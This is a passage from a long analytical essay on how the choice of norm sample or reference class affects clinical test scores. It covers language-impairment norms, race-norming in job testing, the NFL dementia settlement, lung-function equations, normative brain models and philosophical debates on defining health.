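| Specificity | 92.1% | 87.9% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Impaired children found | 126 | 143 | 88 | 109 |
| Impaired children missed | 22 | 5 | 60 | 39 |
| False alarms | 147 | 224 | 66 | 119 |
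| All children flagged | 273 | 367 | 154 | 228 |

At a cutoff of −1.14, leaving impaired children out of the norm sample raises sensitivity by 11.5 percentage points and lowers specificity by 4.2. Peña and colleagues call the increase in false alarms relatively small, and in percentage points it is, but the 4.2 points apply to 1,852 unimpaired children and the 11.5 points to only 148 impaired ones. Therapists therefore find 17 more children who are impaired and mislabel 77 more who are not. Of the 367 children they flag, 224, or 61 per cent, have no impairment.

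The paper concludes that mixed norms reduce classification accuracy, but that depends on how errors are weighted. If every child counts equally, mixed norms classify 1,831 of the 2,000 children correctly at a cutoff of −1.14, while norms that exclude impaired children classify only 1,771 correctly. Excluding impaired children is better only if one considers missing an impaired child more than 4.5 times as bad as mislabelling a typical one. At a cutoff of −1.5, the threshold is about 2.5 times.

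A therapist could also flag the same 367 children by keeping the mixed norms and setting the cut-off at −0.93 standard deviations, which is the same score, 87.66. The make-up of the sample therefore matters most when someone else sets the cut-off in standard deviations, as American school authorities often do. *A comment on test validation* (Daub, Skarakis-Doyle and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which 8 of 45 state education departments imposed severity cut-offs for special education. The cut-offs differed from one another and did not match the accuracy figures in the test manuals.

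DLDandMe's *Determining the Cut Point for Identifying Developmental Language Disorder with Norm-referenced Tests* advises therapists to use the cut-off that a test's own sensitivity and specificity data support. That would settle much of the dispute, but Spaulding and colleagues found such data for only 9 of the 43 tests they reviewed, and the figures were acceptable for only 5. Published figures also need careful reading. For the Australian and New Zealand edition of CELF-5, a widely used language test, Pearson reports that sensitivity falls from 100 per cent at a cut-off of −1 standard deviation to 30 per cent at −2, while specificity stays at 100 per cent. About 16 per cent of the reference population scores below −1, so 100 per cent specificity there would require nearly all of those children to have a disorder. The comparison group of children without a disorder was probably small, or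 made up of children who spoke well.

The simulation separates the groups more cleanly than real tests do. Its scores for impaired children come from a study that used the same −1.14 cut-off to select them, so low scores were part of the reason they were classified as impaired. These children average about 1.9 standard deviations below the other children, compared with 1.34 on published tests. Peña and colleagues acknowledge that a cut-off of −1.34 would identify only about half of the impaired children on the tests they reviewed. In the simulation, it identifies 68 per cent when the norms include impaired children and 88 per cent when they don't.

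### One group of children, two sets of norms

The second edition of the Bayley Scales, a test of infants' and toddlers' development, took its norms from healthy children only. About 10 per cent of the American norm sample for the third edition had developmental difficulties, including Down syndrome and cerebral palsy. Çelik, Ayrancı Sucaklı and Yakut (2020), in *Which Bayley-III cut-off values should be used in different developmental levels?*, gave both editions in a single session to 255 children in Ankara, four-fifths of whom had a diagnosis. The second edition classed 126 children (49.4 per cent) as cognitively delayed, and the third classed 59 (23.1 per cent). Two-word utterances are expected at 23 to 25 months on the second edition and at about 28 to 33 months on the third.

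The norm sample probably explains only part of this difference. Suppose the added 10 per cent scored on average two standard deviations below the rest, with the same spread. A child who scored 85 on healthy-only norms would then score about 90 on the mixed norms, and a child who scored 70 would score about 77. Çelik and colleagues found larger gaps, of 7.5 points at a score of 85 and 13.2 points at 70, even after averaging in the third edition's separate language scale. The publisher had also changed some of the questions. The researchers did not check either edition against an independent diagnosis, so we cannot tell from their figures which one was right.

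The German norms for the third edition, published in 2014, again left out children with obvious developmental deficits. *Comparative analysis of developmental outcomes in very preterm infants* (Hammerl, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) compared 342 very premature children who took the second edition with 307 born later who took the third and were scored on the German norms. At the age of two, 17.1 per cent of the first group and 13.1 per cent of the second had a cognitive delay. The second group's figure was 23.2 per cent if language was counted as well. Neither figure for the second group differed from the first group's by a statistically significant amount. This is what one would expect if the mixed American norms had caused much of the earlier gap, although the two groups were different children, born in different years.

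At 12 months, however, 34.9 per cent of the earlier group were classed as having a motor delay, compared with 15.7 per cent of the later one, although both sets of norms left out impaired children. Of the delayed children in the earlier group who returned a year later, 63 per cent then scored normally. Some may have caught up, but others may never have been delayed.

### What the score is for

Peña and colleagues think the purpose of the test should determine who belongs in the norm sample. A therapist who wants to identify an impairment should compare the child with typical children, but grading its severity requires a sample that includes impaired people. They give the example of patients who have had a stroke or a head injury. Doctors already know what happened to these patients, and healthy people get nearly everything right on the tests, so comparing a patient with healthy people shows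 very little about how badly the patient is affected. The most useful norm sample for these patients may consist of other patients.

In *Inclusion of Individuals With Neurodevelopmental Disorders in Norm-Referenced Language Assessments*, Loveall, Channell and colleagues (2022) accept this rule and add a practical reason for it. People with Down syndrome typically have stronger vocabulary than grammar. A therapist needs to see that difference to plan treatment, but she can't if both scores are the lowest the test can give. On 50 of the 57 tests Loveall and colleagues reviewed, the lowest possible score was from 40 to 59.

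The rule works reasonably well where a diagnosis brings help. McGregor (2020), in *How We Fail Children With Developmental Language Disorder*, writes that children with the disorder have been underserved for more than two decades. A missed child may go without therapy for years, while a wrongly flagged child may lose only an afternoon to further assessment if the school never diagnoses from test scores alone, as textbooks such as Rebus Community's *Language Disorders in School-Age Children and Adolescents* advise. Someone who weighs the harms this way could easily accept 77 false alarms to find 17 more impaired children, unless the false alarms use up therapists' time that impaired children need.

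The two purposes can conflict even here. Where a state gives special education only to children below a severity cut-off, the therapist has to grade severity to decide who gets help. Peña and colleagues recommend mixed norms for grading severity, but these raise low scores and so disqualify some children. For that reason, Loveall and colleagues recommend norms without disabled people when eligibility is at stake. American disability benefits have a similar problem. Freedman and Manly, in a paper commissioned by the National Academies, report that the Social Security Administration requires psychological tests for six conditions that doctors diagnose partly by low intellectual function. Adding more people with low scores to the norm sample would make each applicant look less impaired.

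Suppose a selective school used the simulated test to turn away children with a language impairment. The school would still be identifying a condition, so the rule would still favour norms without impaired children. With a cutoff of −1.14, the school would turn away 94 more children than with mixed norms. Of these, 77 have no impairment, and the other 17 would gain nothing from being identified. The rule gives the therapist and the school the same norm sample because both want to know the same thing about a child, although only the therapist intends to help. To be useful in both cases, the rule would have to depend on what happens to the children who are flagged.

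Leaving impaired children out also requires already knowing who they are, a circularity similar to the one the philosopher Elselijn Kingma finds in statistical definitions of health. The norm sample for the Communication and Symbolic Behavior Scales, which are for children between one and two, excluded every child with a known delay. The developers still presume that at least 10 per cent of the remaining children have delays or disabilities, because few of these conditions are noticed before the age of two.

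### What publishers do now

American publishers have mostly taken McFadden's side. Of the 57 tests in Loveall and colleagues' review, all published since 2002 by five companies, 52 have norm samples that include or may include disabled people. The other five, among them the Test of Integrated Language and Literacy Skills, include none or report none. Where the manuals give a figure, disabled people make up between 3 per cent and about a quarter of the sample. No manual gives the race, ethnicity or social class of the disabled people in it.

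Saying that a norm sample includes disabled people can mean different things. The sample for the Structured Photographic Expressive Language Test was a little over 7 per cent language-impaired, to match the general population. For the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, Pearson states that nobody in the sample met the criteria for a language disorder, yet also reports that 0.9 per cent had a speech or language disorder.

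The norm sample for the Comprehensive Assessment of Spoken Language included children with mild disabilities who spent most of the day in ordinary classrooms, but excluded those with severe ones, such as intellectual disability. The exclusion may have been practical, since a child who hardly speaks cannot easily take a test of speaking. But under Peña and colleagues' rule, this sample is poorly suited both to identifying impairment and to grading its severity. Mildly impaired children should be left out of a sample used for identification because they are the ones a therapist is most likely to miss. Severely impaired children are the most important to include when the sample is used to grade severity.

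Some tests serve both purposes. According to C-Path's *COA At-a-Glance*, therapists use CELF-5 to determine whether a child has a language disorder, to describe it and to plan treatment. About 7 per cent of its American norm sample had a language disorder. The preschool version excluded children who met the criteria for a language disorder, though 4 per cent of its sample received speech and language services. C-Path suggests following children over the years by moving them from the preschool version to CELF-5. In Peña and colleagues' simulated population, a child who scored 85 on norms that excluded impaired children would score 88 on norms that included them, so a child who changed tests could appear to improve a little without speaking any better.

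### Healthy controls only

AI developers who train on healthy controls are following the rule for identification, often more strictly than Peña and colleagues proposed. The simulation left out only the children with a language impairment, but the studies behind the schizophrenia classifier and the Brazilian dementia model also left out people with other conditions, such as addiction or depression. If those people tend to score low, the result is closer to McFadden's truncated curve, and many of the people the system newly flags will have a different condition or be at the low end of normal.

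As with any screening test, false alarms make up a larger share of positive results when the disease is rare. If one person in 100 had the disease, and the system were as accurate as the simulated test whose norm sample excluded impaired children, more than 90 per cent of its positive results would be false alarms. This might be tolerable as a first step before a doctor's examination, if the examination is cheap and harmless. But an insurer that refused cover based on the score would mostly be refusing people who did not have the disease.

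A healthy-only reference is also a poor basis for grading severity. An autoencoder's reconstruction error can show that a scan is unusual, but the developer has no grounds to assume that twice the error means a disease twice as advanced, because the network has never been trained on patients at known stages. Therapists have the same problem when they compare stroke patients with healthy adults. A developer could add a second score based on a sample of patients, so that a doctor sees where a person stands among both healthy people and people with the disease. But a patient sample can be unrepresentative too, particularly if it contains only people sick enough to see a specialist.

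## Separate norms for separate groups

The dispute over language-impaired children was about whom to put in a single norm sample. Testers can also give each group its own norms and compare each person only with others in the same group. When the groups are races, sexes or ages, this is called within-group norming. Few people would object to the age norms for the woman of 74 in the memory example, but norms by race have led to lawsuits and an act of Congress. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and people disagree mainly about what a group's lower average means.

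### Why a group might score lower

Suppose a memory test has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the whole population, and a disadvantaged group averages 45 with the same spread. A clinic that flags everyone more than 1.5 standard deviations below the general mean will flag 16 per cent of the group. If it uses the group's own norms, it will flag 7 per cent.

The group may score lower because its members went to worse schools and have less practice with tests. In that case their memories are as good as anyone's, and the extra 9 per cent are false alarms. Or lead in the water may have damaged their brains when they were children. In that case many of the extra 9 per cent have suffered a real loss, and separate norms would make it look normal. The scores are identical in both cases, and both causes may contribute.

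Supporters of separate norms worry most about false alarms. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* points out that people can score exactly at the average for their age, race and social class and still look abnormal against a sample matched to the national census. *Ethnoracial disparities in cognition are associated with multiple socioeconomic status-stress pathways*, a study of young adults, warns that Black Americans may get a false diagnosis of cognitive impairment if clinicians ignore such differences. *Mild cognitive impairment and neuropsychological examination* reports that Scandinavian norms have differed from the original, often American, norms on every test where researchers compared the two, by enough to contribute to misdiagnosis.

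Opponents reply that race is a poor stand-in for whatever causes the gap. The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology's *Position Statement on Use of Race as a Factor in Neuropsychological Test Norming* (2021) attributes group differences to biased measurement and to environmental factors such as poverty, schooling, health care, discrimination and pollution. Some of these could lower a score without harming the brain, while others could harm it, and a race-based norm adjusts for all of them at once.

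Separate norms often stand in for a missing within-person baseline, and they can mislead badly if they come from people too unlike the patient. *Norm Selection and Application in Socially Responsible Neuropsychological Practice* (Saldana, Cavanagh and colleagues, 2023) describes a bilingual woman of 69 with progressive memory loss. On an animal-naming test, she named 10 animals in 2012, 11 in 2016 and 12 in 2022. One set of norms for Spanish speakers put these scores at about the 1st, 1st and 9th percentiles, and another at the 8th, 28th and 86th. The second set came from people aged 19 to 60, so it probably over-corrected for her age. The first may have under-corrected for education, because it put everyone with ten or more years of schooling in one group.

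Even age norms can hide a person's risk of dementia. Hessler, Tucha and colleagues (2014), in *Age-Correction of Test Scores Reduces the Validity of Mild Cognitive Impairment*, tracked dementia-free people aged 65 and over for three years. They scored the same tests with and without corrections for age and education, and found that correcting for age made the scores worse at predicting dementia. The likely reason is that dementia becomes more common with age, so a low score may be typical at 85 and still indicate a higher risk.

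### Aptitude scores within racial groups

In 1981 the US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, introduced within-group scoring for its General Aptitude Test Battery. State job centres gave the test to job seekers and referred them to employers in order of their scores. Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below, so centres ranking by raw score would have referred few of them. The service therefore converted each raw score into a percentile among workers in the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or "other"). *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (Gottfredson, 1994) gives an example in which a raw score of 300 for certain skilled jobs put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th.

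Employers saw an applicant's percentile but not the applicant's group. Applicants could be misled as well. *Civil Rights* (1991), an article in *Reason* magazine hostile to the practice, describes a man who took the test in Virginia in 1989 and was told in a handout that a score of 50 meant he had beaten 49 per cent of test takers nationwide. The norms actually used only members of his own racial category.

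The Justice Department threatened to sue, and in 1986 the two departments agreed to wait for a review by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the committee's 1989 report, estimates the effects of different rules. If job centres ranked applicants by raw score and referred the top 20 per cent of the majority group, they would refer only about 4 per cent of minority applicants. Within-group scoring would refer 20 per cent of both, and the correlation between score and job performance would fall only from 0.22 to 0.20. Under less favourable assumptions, it would fall from 0.23 to 0.18.

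The committee argued for adjusting scores because a test that predicts job performance only moderately well rejects some people who would have done the job well, and these people are more common in a group with lower scores. It illustrated this with 136 employed carpenters. Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist who opposed adjusting scores, later used the same figures to simulate the effect of an adjustment.

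| | White carpenters | Black carpenters, raw scores | Black carpenters, adjusted scores (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who pass | 60 | 8 | 14 |
| Good workers who fail | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor workers who pass | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| Poor workers who fail | 11 | 24 | 12 |
| Good workers who fail, as a share of all good workers | 15% | 50% | 13% |
| Poor workers who pass, as a share of all who pass | 13% | 38% | 55% |

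With raw scores, a good Black carpenter was more than three times as likely to fail as a good white one. The committee considered this unfair, and suggested adding to each minority score

adjustment = (1 − r²) × m

where r is the correlation between test and job performance and m is the gap between the groups' average scores. A perfect test (r = 1) would need no adjustment. At r = 0.3, about the committee's estimate for this test, the formula closes 91 per cent of the gap, which is almost the same as within-group scoring.

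Gottfredson objects that the committee counted errors in only one direction. An employer wants to know how many of the people who pass will do well, and by that measure raw scores already favoured Black carpenters. The adjustment passes six more good workers and twelve more poor ones. She also argues that the adjustment helps the wrong people. The test's errors hurt low scorers of every race, but an adjustment raises only Black and Hispanic scores, and when employers take the highest scorers first, it mostly benefits people who were already near the top of those groups.

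Both sides used the same counts. No single rule can equalise both percentages in the table unless the test is perfect or the groups have the same distribution of scores and performance. Which one to equalise therefore depends on whether it is worse to turn away a good worker or to hire a poor one, and Gottfredson herself says that such value judgements should be made explicit. The counts are also weak evidence, because there were only 45 Black carpenters, the cut-offs were arbitrary, and the committee acknowledged that supervisors' ratings might be biased.

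In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress prohibited anyone selecting or referring job applicants from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). The list does not include age or disability.

### The NFL settlement

Within-group scoring raised the percentiles of Black job seekers. In the National Football League (NFL) concussion settlement, the same kind of adjustment worked against Black players because a low score qualified a player for money.

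The National Football League (NFL) agreed in 2013 to compensate retired players with brain diseases linked to head injuries. Players claiming for dementia took cognitive tests, which many clinicians scored using norms adjusted for age, sex, education and race. Because Black people in the norm sample had scored lower on average, a Black player's raw score suggested less impairment than the same score from a white player. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* states that race norms set a stricter threshold for Black people to count as impaired.

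*‘Race Norming’ Blamed for Denying Payouts to Ex-NFL Players With Dementia* (Leigh, 2020) reports that league-approved doctors found impairment equivalent to mild or moderate dementia in two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport. Henry did not qualify for a payout after a second evaluation adjusted his scores for race, among other things, and the league appealed against Davenport's claim on the basis of a similar recalculation. The two men sued in August 2020. The league replied that doctors had always been free to decide whether to make the adjustment, but *NFL to End 'Race-Norming' in Brain Injury Settlements* (Athletic Business) reports that the league appealed against some Black players' claims when doctors had not made it.

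In March 2022 a judge approved a plan to remove race from the scoring (Dale, 2022, *Judge approves plan between NFL, players to eliminate racial bias*). That August the Associated Press published the first results in *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests*. Of 646 Black men whose tests were rescored, 61 now counted as having early to moderate dementia, with average awards above $600,000. Nearly 250 more had milder dementia and qualified for up to $35,000 in testing and treatment. These men had the best chance of success because race was the main thing keeping them from qualifying, so the proportion among all Black players would be lower. For almost half of the 646, the result depended on the reference population, though the rescoring does not prove that each man who newly qualified has dementia.

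The league's disability and retirement plans were slower to change. In May 2026, they proposed a deal to stop adjusting for race and to rescore non-white players' tests going back to 2012, according to Bloomberg Government's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026).

Some neuropsychologists did not accept the public criticism. *A Joint Statement by the Sports Neuropsychology Society*, issued with the National Academy of Neuropsychology, objects to the label "race-based norms" because race is only one of several variables in the adjustment. That is true, but the other variables applied to white players too, and for two men of the same age and schooling, only race changed the result.

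A better objection is that the adjustment made more sense in the clinic it was designed for. There it can protect a Black patient from a wrong diagnosis of dementia and the distress and treatment that might follow. AACN lists the harms on both sides and wants clinicians to weigh them case by case. In the settlement, a formula replaced much of this judgement, and the harms were different because a false alarm cost the league money and a missed case left a sick man without compensation.

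AACN supports removing race from the norms, but warns that comparing everyone with a white reference group is not a solution. Most neuropsychological tests have mainly white norm samples, so dropping race could bring back the false alarms. Katherine Possin, the psychologist whose criticism Leigh reports, would measure what race stands in for, such as quality of schooling, literacy, language, occupation and childhood hardship. A race norm treats two Black men of the same age alike even if one went to a good school and the other to a bad one, and these measures could distinguish them. They would also require far more information than most norming studies collect. *A world view*, a review of research on cognitive decline, reports that only 36 per cent of neuropsychological studies stated the participants' ethnic or racial background and only 20 per cent stated the language of testing. Researchers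 would still have to decide whether to adjust for hardship. If childhood poverty has damaged someone's memory, a norm that adjusts for poverty will hide the damage, just as a race norm would.

### Race in lung-function equations

Doctors measure lung function by asking a patient to blow into a machine, and compare the volume of air with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. The international equations published in 2012 by the Global Lung Function Initiative also used race or ethnicity, and gave lower expected volumes for Black people than for white people of the same age, sex and height. Researchers have explained part of the gap by differences in body proportions, but pollution, poverty and illness in childhood can also stunt lung growth. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of equations that does not use race.

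In an invented example, two men are the same age and height, but one is Black and the other is white. The old equations predict 3.4 litres for the Black man and 4.0 for the white man, while the new ones predict 3.7 for both. The standard deviation is 0.5 litres, and the doctor flags anyone with a z-score below −1.64 as impaired. If the Black man blows 2.8 litres, his z-score falls from −1.2 to −1.8 under the new equations, and he now counts as impaired. If the white man blows 3.1 litres, his z-score rises from −1.8 to −1.2, and he no longer does.

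Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated that the change would alter whether 12.5 million people in the United States are classified as having impaired breathing. The number of Black people with one type of impairment, in which the lungs are small but not obstructed, would rise by 141 per cent, and the number of white people with it would fall by 69 per cent. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. The change would also affect whether about 2.3 million people are eligible for certain jobs. A new diagnosis could therefore end a Black firefighter's career, or a surgeon might decide against an operation because the patient's lungs now seem too weak.

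The researchers found that the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, hospital use and death about equally well, so these outcomes don't show which set is right. The choice therefore depends largely on what happens after someone is flagged. The finding also leaves open whether smaller lungs are a harmless difference or an injury. If they are an injury, using separate norms is the same mistake as judging a heavy drinker's liver against the livers of other heavy drinkers.

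### Adding race to models of the brain

Researchers can use normative models, which predict the value expected for each person, to test directly whether including race makes the comparison fairer. Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024) ran this test on cortical thickness in 148 brain regions in *To which reference class do you belong?*. They used scans from the Human Connectome Project (average age around 29) and the UK Biobank (around 63).

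The researchers compared three kinds of model. The first was the existing model, fitted to about 58,000 people, which adjusts for age, sex and scanner site. Nobody knows the racial make-up of those people, because many of the original studies did not collect or share it. The researchers then fitted two new models to people whose self-reported race they knew. One used only age and sex, and the other added race. They deliberately made the training data mostly white because they suspected the older data was too. In the Human Connectome Project, 93 per cent of the 710 training participants were white, 5 per cent Black and 2 per cent Asian. In the UK Biobank, 99.6 per cent of the 29,553 training participants were white.

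A fair model should produce about the same average deviation scores for each racial group. The researchers therefore counted the regions where white participants' scores differed significantly from those of Asian or Black participants.

They also tried to predict each person's race from the deviation scores for all 148 regions. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to tell each group from the other two. They trained it on four fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. The result is an AUC, the chance that the method gives a random member of a group a higher probability of belonging to it than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

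| | Existing model | New model without race | New model with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that differ, white and Asian, Connectome | 40% | 49% | 9% |
| Regions that differ, white and Black, Connectome | 55% | 51% | 5% |
| Regions that differ, white and Asian, Biobank | 17% | 25% | 19% |
| Regions that differ, white and Black, Biobank | 45% | 37% | 7% |
| Average AUC for race, Connectome | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
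| Average AUC for race, Biobank | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

In the two models without race, white participants' scores averaged about zero, while Black and Asian participants had negative scores across much of the brain, meaning their cortex was thinner than the model predicted. A doctor could easily mistake this for disease. Adding race removed most of these differences, except among Asian participants in the Biobank, where the model seemed to over-correct. The raw prediction errors improved less, and still differed between groups in 51 to 55 per cent of regions.

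Adding race to the model also failed to remove race from the scores, and on average race became slightly easier to predict. One plausible explanation is that the training data included so few non-white people. Only about 14 of the 710 participants (2 per cent) were Asian, and the model had to estimate an adjustment for each of 148 regions from them. Any error in those estimates would affect every Asian person in the test set in the same way, leaving a pattern that another program could recognise. The AUC for that group rose from 0.76 to 0.95, which fits this explanation, though the study did not test it.

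The existing model's results are hard to compare with the others because the researchers tested it on different and larger groups of people, and small differences are more likely to be statistically significant in larger groups. Its high AUC in the Biobank is also less impressive than it looks, because the test group was 98 per cent white and the method correctly labelled only 9 per cent of Asian people and 7 per cent of Black people.

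The racial categories were also crude. "Asian" mostly meant South Asian in the Biobank and probably East Asian in the Connectome. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that nobody should interpret their group differences as biological, since race stands in for many social and environmental influences, and they call for more representative data. More data would improve the estimates for each group but would not show a doctor whether a group's thinner cortex is harmless or the result of, say, untreated high blood pressure. A race-adjusted model would remove the group difference in either case.

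### Several comparison groups at once

The MMPI-3, a long personality questionnaire that psychologists use in clinics, courts and hiring, avoids some of these difficulties by keeping its general norms and adding comparison groups. Pearson's *MMPI-3 Comparison Groups*, a list from March 2026, has 26 groups for the English version and two for the Spanish one. The general norm sample has 810 men and 810 women. Other groups include 2,036 people applying to be police officers, 584 parents in custody disputes, 516 prison inmates and 1,542 people awaiting spinal procedures. A psychologist can compare a person's score with the general norms and then with the scores of people in the same situation.

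Suppose a mother in a custody dispute denies even the small faults that most people admit to, and gets a T-score of 65 on a scale that measures this. Her score is 1.5 standard deviations above the general mean, so the psychologist might suspect her of lying. But if parents in custody disputes average 58 with a standard deviation of 11, she is only 0.64 standard deviations above their mean. Most parents in court try to look good, and she is doing so a little more than most. Comparing her with these parents helps explain her high score but doesn't replace the general comparison, and the psychologist may still decide that her answers are too flattering to rely on.

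The reliability of the extra groups depends on their samples. The community mental health patients all came from one centre in a Midwestern city. The students took the test for extra course credit, and the airline pilot group has only 204 people. Pearson lists 307 men and 292 women among disability claimants, but 1,270 people in the combined group, so one of its figures must be wrong. For the six groups of job candidates, it gives only combined figures for men and women, which fits the 1991 ban on adjusting employment tests by sex.

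A comparison group also does not show what is healthy. An inmate who is as suspicious of other people as the average inmate may be reacting sensibly to prison, or may need help, as many other inmates may.

### Norms for autistic and other disabled people

Developers could build norms for autistic people in the same way. Suppose an autistic boy of eight speaks in two-word phrases. General norms put him below the 1st percentile, as they did last year, so they are little help in judging his progress. Comparing him with other autistic eight-year-olds could show that he is catching up with them, or that he is falling behind for reasons autism alone does not explain, in which case the therapist might check his hearing.

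Doctors already use special growth charts for children with Down syndrome, who are usually shorter than other children. These show whether a child is growing unusually slowly for someone with the condition. But a body mass index chart based on children with Down syndrome can make excess weight look normal, because many of them are overweight. Hatch-Stein, Zemel and colleagues measured body fat in children with Down syndrome in 2016 and found that the general chart was better at identifying those over ten with excess body fat.

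For autism, the variety within the group is a bigger obstacle. Some autistic people never speak, while others speak fluently. Suppose half the autistic children in a norm sample average 2.5 standard deviations below the general mean for vocabulary and the other half, who are fluent, average the same as the general mean, with a standard deviation of 1 in each half. The combined group has a mean of −1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.6, but a score at that mean is not typical of either half. A fluent autistic girl whose vocabulary has fallen to −1.5 is at the 7th percentile among fluent autistic children but the 45th among all autistic children, so norms for the whole group would hide her difficulty.

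One answer is to divide the group further. In 1998, Carter, Volkmar and colleagues published supplementary norms for autistic people on the Vineland scales of everyday skills. They divided their 684 participants into four groups, based on whether a person spoke and whether they were under ten. Finer divisions soon require too many participants. Six age bands, three levels of language and two of intellectual ability make 36 groups, and at EFPA's 200 people per group, a developer would need 7,200 autistic participants.

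The developer would also need to decide who counts as autistic. A sample of people with a diagnosis leaves out those whom doctors have missed, many of them women and older adults. In 2013 the American diagnostic manual merged Asperger's disorder into autism spectrum disorder, which brought more fluent speakers into the category. Norms based on the new category would make some non-speaking children look further behind, even with the same abilities.

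Even when separate norms come from a large and careful sample, they can hide a real harm that is common in the group. Anxiety is common among autistic people, so an autistic woman might be at the 50th percentile for anxiety among autistic adults and the 90th among adults in general. A psychologist who saw only the first figure might leave treatable anxiety alone. Reporting both figures would let the psychologist see that her anxiety is high by general standards and ask whether she wants treatment.

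## Whether normal function is a fact or a choice

If biology determined whether the anxious autistic woman should be compared with autistic adults or with adults in general, neither her psychologist nor a developer automating the comparison would have to choose. The philosopher Christopher Boorse has argued since the 1970s that biology does determine the right comparison group, at least for health and disease. Philosophers call this group a reference class, and much of the dispute about his theory concerns how he picks it.

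### Health as typical function

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, builds his definition in four steps.

1. The reference class is an age group of one sex of one species, for example girls aged seven to nine.
2. The function of a body part is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that class. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping keeps people alive and the sound of the heartbeat does not.
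3. A person is healthy if every part is ready to do its work at least as efficiently as is typical for the class.
4. A disease is an internal state that reduces some part's efficiency below the typical level.

For Boorse, an unusual trait counts as disease only if some part of the body works less well than is typical. Red hair and a long-distance runner's heart are both unusual and healthy. By the same standard, a brain scan that an autoencoder reconstructs badly does not show disease unless some part of the brain also works less well than usual. Boorse needs separate reference classes because what is typical changes with age and sex. Being unable to walk, for example, is abnormal in an adult but not in a baby. He thought some comparisons might also need separate classes for race.

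He believes that the definition involves no value judgements, because whether pumping blood helps people survive is a causal question and how well hearts usually pump can be measured. He also points out that a disease can benefit someone and that a healthy person can be badly off. Catching cowpox, which is a disease, could save someone's life during a smallpox epidemic. Being short may spoil a life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. Haemophilia is a disease because human blood typically clots, but being unable to regrow a leg is not, however useful that ability would be, because humans typically lack it. Calling a condition a disease also doesn't settle whether doctors should intervene, since they prescribe contraceptives to healthy people and may leave a harmless disease alone.

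Boorse admits that the line between typical and subnormal efficiency is a convention. He considers this mostly academic, because most diseases reduce some function by an amount that is unusual by any reasonable standard. That is plausible for a failing kidney but less so for memory or talkativeness, where many people are close to any line one could draw. He also left mental health out of the 1977 argument because it was too controversial, although he thought a legitimate concept of mental health would have to work like the physical one.

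### Kingma's argument

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, attacks the reference classes. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. On Boorse's theory, whether someone is healthy depends on the reference class.
2. Some reference classes give absurd verdicts, so the theory works only with the right ones.
3. No empirical fact determines which classes are the right ones.
4. People therefore choose the classes by relying on what they already think about who is healthy, and that may reflect their values.
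5. So the theory cannot show, free of values, that a disputed condition is a disease.

To support the second premise, she imagines a separate reference class for heavy drinkers. Suppose doctors score liver function on a scale where men of 50 average 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and heavy drinkers of the same age average 70, with the same standard deviation. A drinker who scores 68 has a z-score of −3.2 among all men of his age and −0.2 among heavy drinkers. His liver is healthy by the second comparison. Boorse cannot reject this class on the ground that its members have damaged livers, because his theory is meant to determine whose livers are damaged.

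Boorse describes an acceptable reference class as "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". Kingma looks for a fact that would justify each of the words "natural", "uniform" and "design".

If "natural" means occurring in nature, it includes people with pneumonia. If it means common, it excludes queen bees because they are rare, but includes short-sighted people because there are many of them. It might mean belonging to a natural kind, a grouping that reflects a real division in the world. But men and people with Down's syndrome both have recognisable features with a genetic cause, so it is hard to see why only men would be a natural kind.

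Uniformity does no better, because people with a genetic syndrome often resemble one another so closely that doctors recognise the condition easily.

Defining "design" as the traits people are born with is difficult because some diseases are inborn and some animals acquire their sex after birth. Defining it as what evolution has preserved is also difficult, because Boorse himself rejects evolutionary history as a guide to physiological function, and natural selection maintains sickle-cell anaemia, which is a disease.

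Kingma then invents a rival theory, the XST, which differs from Boorse's only in also using sexual orientation to define reference classes. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with a typical contribution to reproduction. Boorse accepts this but denies that it makes homosexuality bad or in need of treatment. On the XST, the reference class for gay men is other gay men, so they count as healthy. Both theories are compatible with the same measurements of every man, so no further measurement would show which is correct. Whether homosexuality is a disease then depends on whether sexual orientation should define a reference class. Kingma thinks people's answers may reflect their ideas about normal sexual attraction.

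### Looking for a fact that picks the class

The heavy drinkers are a weaker example than they seem. To account for diseases that nearly everybody has, such as tooth decay, Boorse extends his definition to any limitation on function caused by environmental agents. Alcohol is such an agent, so the drinker's liver would be diseased even if every man in his reference class had one like it. Lungs stunted by pollution would also be diseased, whatever was typical for the patient's race. But the extension does not cover conditions with internal causes. Boorse says that on his view there can be no universal genetic disease, so if people with Down's syndrome were their own reference class, the syndrome's typical effects would count as healthy.

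Jakub Wiśniewski proposed a factual test to exclude such classes. A class is acceptable if the features its members share do not reduce their chances of survival and reproduction below the average for the species. Kingma (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, replies that this would exclude men, who die younger than women in nearly all societies. If the test allowed small reductions, it would accept the class of people with a common cold.

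Old people also have worse prospects than average, but Wiśniewski answers that age itself does not cause this. Kingma objects that if only causes matter, people with glucose in their urine also become an acceptable reference class, because the glucose is a sign of diabetes, not the cause of the harm. If the cause does not matter, the test excludes newborn babies, who have a high death rate but are not ill merely because they are newborn.

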